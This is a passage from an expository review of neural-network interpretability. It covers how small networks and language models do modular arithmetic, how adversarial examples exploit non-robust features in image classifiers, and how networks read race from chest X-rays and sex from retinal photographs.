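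Ablations supported this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. The hidden neurons also mostly kept the frequencies separate, although nothing would have pushed a linear layer to do so. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

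Four more training runs produced networks with the same periodic structure, but each had its own three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31 cycles. Someone comparing individual neurons across the runs would have found little in common, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk.

The formula also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training with only its final five frequencies. This restricted version began to improve well before accuracy on unseen pairs did. The waves formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 sweeps, and the sudden jump came afterwards, as the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorized. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers have demonstrated this way of tracking progress most completely for grokking.

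This is the clearest case of the third of the five obstacles listed earlier, a simple quantity in a form that people do not recognize. The activation of a neuron tuned to 42 cycles rises and falls 42 times as one input goes from 0 to 112. People would not identify that pattern by looking at which numbers activate the neuron.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two kinds of transformer on a clock with 59 hours. One kind had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

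The second kind didn't fit the Clock formula well. Zhong and colleagues proposed that it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the seven-hour example, the midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at about 231°, half the sum of the two angles. Doubling this gives about 463°, which is 103° after a full turn. That is the position of 2, the same answer as before. A layer of ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. They called this method the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc inside the circle.

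The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the center of the circle. The numbers 6 and 3 also add up to 2, but they sit almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the center and the score for 2 falls accordingly. The formula is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a 12-hour clock the method can fail completely. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, yet the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The trained network got around this by using several circles. With one circle it got 32.8% of the sums right, with three 91.4%, and with all six in its embeddings 100%.

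For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The Clock formula is wrong for this network, but 75% is high enough that a researcher who had tested only that formula might have thought it was mostly right.

Many networks fitted neither. By the researchers' strict standard, 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, compared with only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those networks for later.

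McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one scheme, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, apart from 1, but each wave still narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is close on all the circles. The number of frequencies needed to make the right answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and counts from trained networks agreed with this.

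Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined hundreds of trained networks, and one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the hidden neurons of a given frequency formed the same flat disc. Adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza, gives a disc, while adding their angles, as in the Clock, would give another circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

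If they are right, the special frequencies, the peak at the right answer and the ablations that support both still hold in the account by Nanda and colleagues. Its second step, in which the separate waves for a and b become waves for a+b, would need rewriting.

### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Researchers disagreed more sharply over a related task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them (subject to a few conditions). Another group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network is given two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both in turn.

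Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that doing two in turn corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks learn to do this, and that the Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. On their account, the embeddings store the matrices and the hidden layer multiplies them. The output layer then multiplies the product by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix. The candidate's score is the trace of the result (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest for the right answer. In their main network, the traces from two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%.

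Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Instead, most neurons sorted rearrangements into a few classes, known as cosets. One neuron might add a number for the first rearrangement to a number for the second. The sum is zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts a certain object in a certain place, so any other sum rules that placement out. There are 25 combinations of object and place, which together identify every rearrangement.

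Stander and colleagues also explained why the traces had fitted so well. The number of cosets that a candidate shares with the right answer rises and falls with the trace, so the scores are consistent with both accounts. If their own account is right, a neuron that only has to distinguish zero from everything else should work better with an absolute value than with a ReLU, which also turns negative totals into zero. When they made this swap in trained networks, accuracy was perfect and the loss fell.

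Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that neither explanation was complete. They noticed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, which accounts for both the matrix patterns and the cosets. They also set a stricter test, that a good explanation should let people prove a network gets at least a certain share of cases right in less time than it takes to try them all. Using the coset explanation, they could not prove an accuracy above zero for any of 100 networks. Using their own, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every case. They could prove nothing for roughly half, and many of those networks departed from the explanation in specific ways.

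A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the proofs use the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before. Such experiments may be better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one.

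### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and some also use waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with six to eight billion weights each. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. All three represented a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. With only one circle, this shape would be a helix. For 27 + 85, the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, 2, the circle that repeats every 100 gives the last two digits, 12, and the line can separate 112 from 12.

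To test this, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with one wrong number and replaced that number's activations with those for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 8.3 points. Activations rebuilt from the helix alone, which has nine components, raised it by 7.2 points, and those rebuilt from a polynomial of similar size raised it by 3.1. The helix did less well on other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it raised the score by 5.2 points, compared with 7.9 for the full activations, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways that nobody has described.

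Kantamneni and Tegmark believe that the models add by the Clock method. In GPT-J, they found that layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not find the exact operation that combines the two helices, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. The 2025 work on discs disputes this same step.

Some of the neurons involved are easy to describe in ordinary terms. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of the sum, its tens digit, and whether it is odd or even. The last digit and parity are periodic, with periods of 10 and 2.

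*Assign and Add* (2026) presents evidence that a trained transformer uses the same circuit whether a modular sum contains plain numbers or variables that stand for them. It is less certain how far such findings apply to other models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves in the number representations of language models generally, but whether a simple linear rule can recover a number's remainder depends on the training data, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into units). In models trained from scratch only on addition, the tokenizer determines whether waves appear at all.

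## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". People classifying pictures look for things they can name, such as ears or wheels. Classifiers also rely on patterns too faint for people to notice, which is the first of the five obstacles listed earlier. The evidence comes from pictures that researchers altered to make a classifier fail.

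### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known case. Researchers added a faint pattern to a photo of a panda, and a network classified the altered photo as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two photos look the same to people.

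Finding such a change takes little more than the arithmetic of training. Backpropagation gives the slope of the error for every weight, and one further step back gives the slope for every pixel. The attacker leaves the weights alone and picks a wrong class t. The attacker then adjusts the pixels, in many small steps, to lower the loss L that the network would have if t were the right answer:

x_adv = the image x′ with the lowest L(x′, t) among all images within a distance ε of the original x.

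The limit ε keeps the change small. A common limit for each pixel is 4 of the 255 steps between black and white.

Many adversarial examples fool networks other than the one the attacker used to make them, often into giving the same wrong label. Researchers first assumed that these failures came from noise, and that attacks exploited accidents a network might have memorized from its training photos. That would not explain why the examples fool other networks, because each one should then fool only the network used to make it.

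### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the attacks work by changing something that really does predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, there are two definitions:

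- A feature is useful if it goes with the right class on average: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every image: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one.

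A made-up example shows how a feature can be very useful and still easy to reverse. Suppose each photo has 10,000 pixels, and a fixed pattern marks every pixel with a plus or a minus. In photos of dogs, the plus pixels are on average half a level brighter than usual, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the minus pixels are half a level darker. In photos of cats, the plus pixels are darker and the minus pixels brighter by the same amount. Single pixels vary from photo to photo with a standard deviation of 20 levels, so nobody could see a difference of half a level. But a neuron can average all the pixels after reversing the sign of the minus ones. If the pixels vary independently, averaging shrinks the random variation by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.2 levels. The average is then 0.5 ± 0.2 for a dog and −0.5 ± 0.2 for a cat, so its sign gives the right animal 99.4% of the time.

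An attacker can darken every plus pixel by one level and brighten every minus pixel by one level. This lowers the average for a dog from 0.5 to −0.5, the typical value for a cat, and the feature's usefulness falls from 0.93 to −0.93. If a pale muzzle makes part of the photo 30 levels brighter, the same attack would still leave that part 29 levels brighter.

### The relabeling experiment

To find out whether real photos contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabeled. They went through these steps:

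1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary photos.
2. For each training photo, pick a new class at random. A photo of a dog might get "cat".
3. Alter the photo slightly, until the classifier assigns it to the new class. To people it still shows a dog.
4. Label the altered photo with the new class.
5. Train a second network from scratch on the altered photos and their new labels.
6. Test the second network on ordinary, unaltered photos that neither network has trained on, and count an answer as right only if it is the true class.

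In a second version, they replaced the random choice in step 2 with a fixed rule that, for instance, relabeled all dogs as cats. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photos into a few broad classes.

| What the network trained on | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
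| Altered photos, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The second network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photos correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although a person who studied its training set would have learned nothing true about cats. Because the labels were random, the training photos labeled "cat" showed all ten classes in equal numbers, so only the faint alterations, and not ears or muzzles, helped predict the label. If these alterations were accidents of the first network, ordinary photos would not contain them, and learning them would not have helped the second network in the test. Ordinary photos of cats must therefore contain something like the alterations that the first network associates with "cat".

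In this version, a small alteration might also shift the visible features slightly toward the new class, and the second network could learn from that shift. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule avoids this problem. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns the visible features will call ordinary dogs cats and score worse than guessing. The second network still got 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, even though it could also have learned the visible features, which indicated the wrong classes.

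The same idea explains why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Networks that learn from similar photos find similar patterns, and an attack that changes those patterns misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the relabeled photos. The designs that learned most from these photos were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

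### What accuracy costs without these patterns

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features. At each step, the computer alters the current training images to mislead the network, then trains it on the altered images with their true labels. Relying on a feature that these alterations can reverse now raises the error, so the network learns not to use it.

Training a classifier to resist attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet photos. The ordinary version gets 76.2% right. Versions trained against weak, moderate and strong attacks get 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8%.

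In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabeling experiment on five collections of small medical images. On tissue slides, the network trained only on relabeled images reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on the slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. But when the researchers blurred the test images or damaged them in other ways, the adversarially trained networks did better. On the retinal scans, the ordinary network fell to 27.7%, while the adversarially trained one reached 60.9%. The faint patterns help only when new images come from the same kind of source as the training images.

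These gaps give a rough estimate of the accuracy lost in making a classifier understandable to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a classifier relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. An explanation of ResNet-50 in terms of ears and wheels would leave out part of what it uses. Someone who wants a complete explanation in such terms has to train a different network and accept more errors. The estimate is rough because adversarial training is also harder in other ways, and some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with fragile features.

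It also doesn't remove them cleanly. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, by altering images until they produced the same activations in an adversarially trained network as the original photos. They found that an ordinary network trained on this set resisted attacks fairly well. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set and tested a network trained on it with a larger attack. The network classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the set still contained fragile features.

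### Discovery or artifact?

Buckner argues that a pattern may predict the class in new photos without revealing a fact about dogs that people could not detect. People debating adversarial examples had treated every pattern as either signal or noise, and he adds a third category, the artifact. An artifact can be useful for prediction, like a signal, but the instrument helps to produce it.

Lens flare is his simplest example. The bright spots in a photo reliably indicate where the light sources are, but their shape and color depend as much on the lens as on the lights. His most personal example is the migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that drifts across the field of view. Sunlight flickering through the trees set off these auras in a forest near a German town. During his time in Germany he had them only there, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though it was not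 a feature of the forest.

The waves described in the previous section produce another artifact. Adding up more and more waves can reproduce almost any curve, but the sum overshoots where the curve jumps. Further waves move the overshoot closer to the jump but don't eliminate it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but its peak is not the height of the curve. Artifacts hinder theory because they support correct predictions while leading people to attribute properties of the instrument to the thing they are studying.

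We also can't dismiss a pattern just because people don't see it. Many birds have a fourth type of color receptor, and plumage that looks drab to us may be strikingly patterned to them. Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds found after that date to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that had served our ancestors well. This is a reason to trust our own categories as a starting point, but it doesn't rule out that other categories could work too.

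Buckner suggests three ways to tell the two apart. The first is to find out what causes a pattern. For example, some image-generating networks produced faint checkerboards until researchers traced them to the spacing of one operation's steps across the image and corrected that spacing. Goh had already begun to sort fragile features by how they arise. Some combine many signals that are each too weak to be useful, as the made-up pixel pattern does, and Buckner thinks a mature science might keep these. Others mix a robust feature with a useless fragile one, and the robust feature alone would work better. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their experiment rules out this second kind as an explanation, because a network trained on such mixtures would have failed on ordinary photos.

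Buckner's second test is triangulation, which means studying the same data with many different methods. A pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artifact of any one method. The third test is intervention. Medication can stop a migraine aura without changing anything in the forest. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is real. Photographs are poorly suited to this test because editing the pixels of a dog's picture doesn't change the dog. One would have to change something about the animal, such as its coat, and see whether the pattern also changed.

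### Changing the network and changing the training

Triangulation is easier to carry out, and later work has in effect done it several times. The mildest version keeps the design and the training method and changes only the random starting weights. Crawford and colleagues used this method to train four extra copies of a classifier. If an attack on the original also changes the average output of the copies, it has probably altered a pattern that all the networks use. If the average output barely changes, the attack exploits a flaw specific to the original network, which they call an adversarial bug.

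They found both kinds. Small attacks often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly changed shared patterns. The two kinds also behave differently when someone slightly rotates, crops or recolors the altered image. Images altered by standard attacks kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those deliberately made not to carry over to other networks went back to the true class. So the title of the 2019 paper is too strong as a general statement, though Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. Their finding that useful but fragile patterns exist still holds, because it requires only that some attacks change such patterns.

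In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) prepared some images that contained mainly the fragile patterns of an ordinary classifier and others that contained mainly robust ones. They trained networks on these images by four methods. One was the usual training with labels. In the other three, which use no labels, a network learns to recognize two altered copies of the same image as related (contrastive learning), to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise (diffusion). To test what each network had learned, they trained a simple linear classifier on its activations and divided that classifier's accuracy by the accuracy they got with natural images.

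On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the fragile patterns kept 65% of normal accuracy when the network learned from labels, but only 14% when it learned by removing noise. Robust features kept 88% and 86%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest figures across the four methods were 31% for fragile patterns and 79% for robust features. Patterns taken from a contrastive network worked poorly for a network trained with labels, which reached 19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while another contrastive network reached 60%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

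Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of training, and that a feature is truly useful only if it works across several. By Buckner's second test, this counts against calling the patterns discoveries. It doesn't settle the matter, because a training method can miss a pattern that is there. In the made-up example, the pattern shifts each pixel by half a level against a background variation of 20. It identifies the animal 99.4% of the time, but a network trained to fill in hidden patches would do almost as well if it ignored the pattern. The pattern still correlates with the class in the photos, whichever networks can use it. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "useful", which Ilyas and colleagues use for a pattern that predicts the label and Li and colleagues use for one that helps with whatever a network might be trained to do.

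Fragile patterns can also cause errors in unaltered photos. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a moderately robust version on 50,000 ImageNet photos. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 photos, and the robust one alone was right on 2,140. When they removed the finest detail from those 2,140 photos, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. They attribute its original errors to fine detail that pointed to the wrong class. However, some recovery was bound to happen, because they had selected only photos that the ordinary network got wrong, and any change to them could only raise its score.

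Their other results are harder to dismiss. When they transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified photo onto other photos, the network gave those photos the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail rarely misleads the network outside its original photo. Cropping 2% from the edges and enlarging the photos again removed 738 photos from the group of 2,140 and added 873 new ones. Networks of different designs had mostly different photos in this group. The cause of these errors therefore depends on the network at least as much as on the photo, as one would expect of an artifact.

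### A possible link to superposition

Another possible cause is how the network stores its features. Under the superposition hypothesis, discussed in a later section, a network gives its many features overlapping directions, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by only 0.2 raises the "cat" reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, even though nothing catlike has been added to the image.

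Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could only measure superposition indirectly and could not change it to test its effect on attacks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but did not show that it is necessary. In their artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed once every class had its own dimension. In image classifiers with ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes very well when the classes had to share two dimensions (a correlation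 of 0.89), but poorly when they had ten dimensions (0.16).

Ilyas and colleagues describe the invisible patterns as faint properties of the photos. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the patterns are combinations of many features, each useful in its own right, that happen to overlap inside the network. If so, people might be able to understand the individual features even if the combination looks like noise, and the obstacle would be the second of the five rather than the first. Gorton and Lewis offer this as a possible reading of the relabeling experiment and did not test it.

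The two accounts may also be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to overlap. But Elimadi had deliberately made the faint features 30 times weaker than the others, and the network's task was to reproduce its input, not to classify images.

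## Networks that read race from X-rays and sex from the retina

The faint patterns in ordinary photos only help with tasks that people already do well, such as telling a dog from a cat. With medical images, networks have succeeded at tasks that specialists could not do at all, such as telling a patient's race from an X-ray or a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. In both cases, researchers knew that the networks had found something and then had to work out what it was.

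### Race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally believed that medical images do not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, tested this on three collections of chest X-rays, with about 680,000 images of some 209,000 patients in total. Neural networks had to identify each patient's self-reported race as Asian, Black or White. The researchers treat race as a social and legal category and point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them.

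Networks tested on new patients from the collection they had trained on had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, and those tested on one of the other two collections had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98. Networks for other kinds of images, which only had to tell Black patients from White ones, reached about 0.9 on X-rays of the hand and neck, 0.87 to 0.96 on CT scans of the chest, and 0.81 on mammograms. A quirk of one hospital's equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

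### The explanations that failed

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations in two ways. They either gave a model only the suspected cue and measured how well the model predicted race, or removed the cue from the images or held it constant and checked whether the network still worked. Chang and colleagues had used the second method in particle physics, but removing a suspected cue from the X-rays never destroyed the networks' ability to predict race.

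| Suspected cue | AUC from the cue alone | AUC from images without the cue, or with it held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 | 0.91 to 0.95 (patients with no disease finding) |
| Bone density | not tested | 0.96 and 0.95 (Black patients, two collections) |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 | not tested |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 | not tested |

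Some of these tests are stronger than others. The researchers tried to remove bone by clipping image brightness at 60%, but they acknowledge that some may have remained. When they trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, its AUC dropped clearly, to 0.75, but was still well above what the disease labels could provide.

The researchers also looked for a part of the image that revealed race. They divided the X-rays into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a network given only one square did almost as well as with the whole image, although some squares held little information. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with both. The researchers also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Covering the highlighted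 regions lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

Filtering the images also failed to show what the networks were using. An image, like the number tables in the clock-arithmetic network, can be rewritten as a sum of waves, with slow waves for broad shapes and fast waves for fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the slow waves, which blurs the image, and the networks performed well until the blurring was severe. A high-pass filter keeps only the fast waves, and the networks still performed well on high-pass images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when the images were shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks did better than guessing even at 4 by 4 pixels.

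Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the networks' ability to read race from X-rays to any location, range of frequencies or known difference in anatomy, but they left open that many features together might account for part of it. Their tests could have missed such a combination, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a cue follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread, and the group averages are d standard deviations apart. Its AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When independent, equally strong cues are combined, d grows with the square root of their number. A cue as weak as body-mass index, with an AUC of 0.55, has a d of 0.178. Together, 224 independent cues of that strength have a d of 2.66 and an AUC of 0.97.

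Testing these cues one at a time would make each look useless, and removing any ten would still leave the AUC at 0.967, so neither test would expose them. A radiologist might be able to name every cue, but there would be too many of them, each too faint to notice. The calculation shows that a network could reach an AUC of 0.97 without any single hidden sign of race, though it doesn't show that these networks work this way.

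### Later findings about the cause

One later proposal is that the information about race lies in the shades of gray rather than the anatomy. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race*, tested this with histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. Scrambling the pixels of an X-ray would not change its histogram, so the histogram doesn't show the ribs or lungs. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that race could still be identified from the histograms alone.

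This is compatible with another result from Gichoya and colleagues, who got an AUC of only 0.50 from average pixel values, because an average discards most of the information in a histogram. For example, an image in which every pixel has a brightness of 100 has the same average as one in which half the pixels are at 50 and half at 150.

Sutariya and Petersen cite Lotter (2024), who found that technical settings, such as the position from which an X-ray is taken, contribute strongly to race recognition. Correcting for these settings reduced underdiagnosis bias, a tendency to miss disease more often in some groups than in others. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that the imaging process did not depend on race in two of their collections. If it did, part of what the networks recognized came from hospital practice rather than from patients' bodies.

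Position alone cannot explain the high scores, though. For a cue with only two values, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference in how often the cue occurs in the two groups. An AUC of 0.97 would require hospitals to use one position for, say, 97% of one group and 3% of the other. Gichoya and colleagues also found that networks still recognized race well when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital.

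Networks that identify race from heart scans appear to use both anatomy and image artifacts. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), networks distinguished Black from White patients very accurately from a single magnetic resonance image of the heart. They responded most strongly to areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and to flaws in the image. When researchers removed the heart from the images, accuracy stayed high, but it fell when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. These findings are more specific than any for chest X-rays, but they identify regions of the image, not the features within them.

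### Does a diagnostic network use race?

The practical worry is that a network trained to detect disease might also learn to recognize race, and that this might influence its diagnoses. Researchers often test for this by keeping the diagnostic network's hidden layers unchanged and training a new output layer to predict race from them. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that even if the new layer predicts race accurately, this is not enough to show that the diagnostic network uses race.

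A hidden layer can encode race even if the diagnosis doesn't use it. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, its disease score is h₁ + h₂, and a new output layer computes a race score as h₁ − h₂. A patient with activations of 3 and 1 has a disease score of 4 and a race score of 2. A patient with activations of 1 and 3 has the same disease score but a race score of −2. In other networks the two scores might rise and fall together, and the diagnosis would then depend on race as well. One has to examine the output weights to tell these cases apart.

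Gichoya and colleagues concluded that diagnostic networks appear to use their ability to recognize race. Later evidence is more reassuring. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker and colleagues found about as much information about race in networks trained to diagnose a single disease as in a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photos. This suggests that learning to diagnose added little information about race.

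Sutariya and Petersen ran the same kind of test. They added a new output layer to their diagnostic network, and it predicted race with an AUC of 0.64 on the collection used for training and 0.62 on another. These figures are far below 0.97, but they measure something different, because the hidden layers had learned to detect disease, not race.

The two researchers then tried to remove the information about race. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for race on the outside collection from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely changed the AUC for diagnosis (0.742 before, 0.738 after). Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race to 0.57, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. On the original collection, neither method changed the AUC for race much. Some of the information is evidently outside the lungs, but neither method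 removed all of it.

### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the optic disc (a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the fovea (a small pit that gives the sharpest vision), and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. Ophthalmologists look at these photographs every day but had not known that they differed between men and women. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted a person's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97. This was a side result of a study on predicting the risk of heart disease, which used nearly 1.8 million photographs from UK Biobank and the American screening service EyePACS.

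Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated this result. Poplin and colleagues had not shared the network, and their saliency maps highlighted the fovea and the optic disc without showing what was special about them. Ophthalmologists had speculated about the thickness of the optic nerve, the shape of the vessels, and even traces of mascara.

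Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs and got 82.9% of cases right, which they regarded as a successful reproduction. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, that accuracy corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91, so their network probably performed less well than the original.

Dieck and colleagues also tested whether their network was detecting a patchwork in women's retinas that men lack. Such a patchwork might arise because most women have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the patchwork, and a network that relied on it should classify them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

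Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported a stronger replication in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. The clinicians wrote no code and used a Google service to design the network. After training on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, the network reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

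Most of this drop came from patients with disease at the fovea. The network was right for 69.4% of them, and for 85.4% of the other Moorfields patients. The fovea may therefore be important for the prediction, although a diseased eye can differ from a healthy one in other ways. The network was also right for 77.0% of the photographs that specialists considered too poor to grade, so the signal is still detectable in bad images here as well.

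Some networks have scored lower. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024) reports that Munk and colleagues reached 0.80 with fundus photographs. They reached 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina, which suggests that some of the difference between the sexes lies in the retina's depth.

### Rebuilding the signal from measurements

In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues at Kagoshima University in Japan tested how well they could predict sex without a neural network, using properties of the retina that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure. They measured the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the color at several places around it. One of their color measures is the red share, R/(R + G + B), which is 0.5 for a spot with red, green and blue values of 150, 90 and 60.

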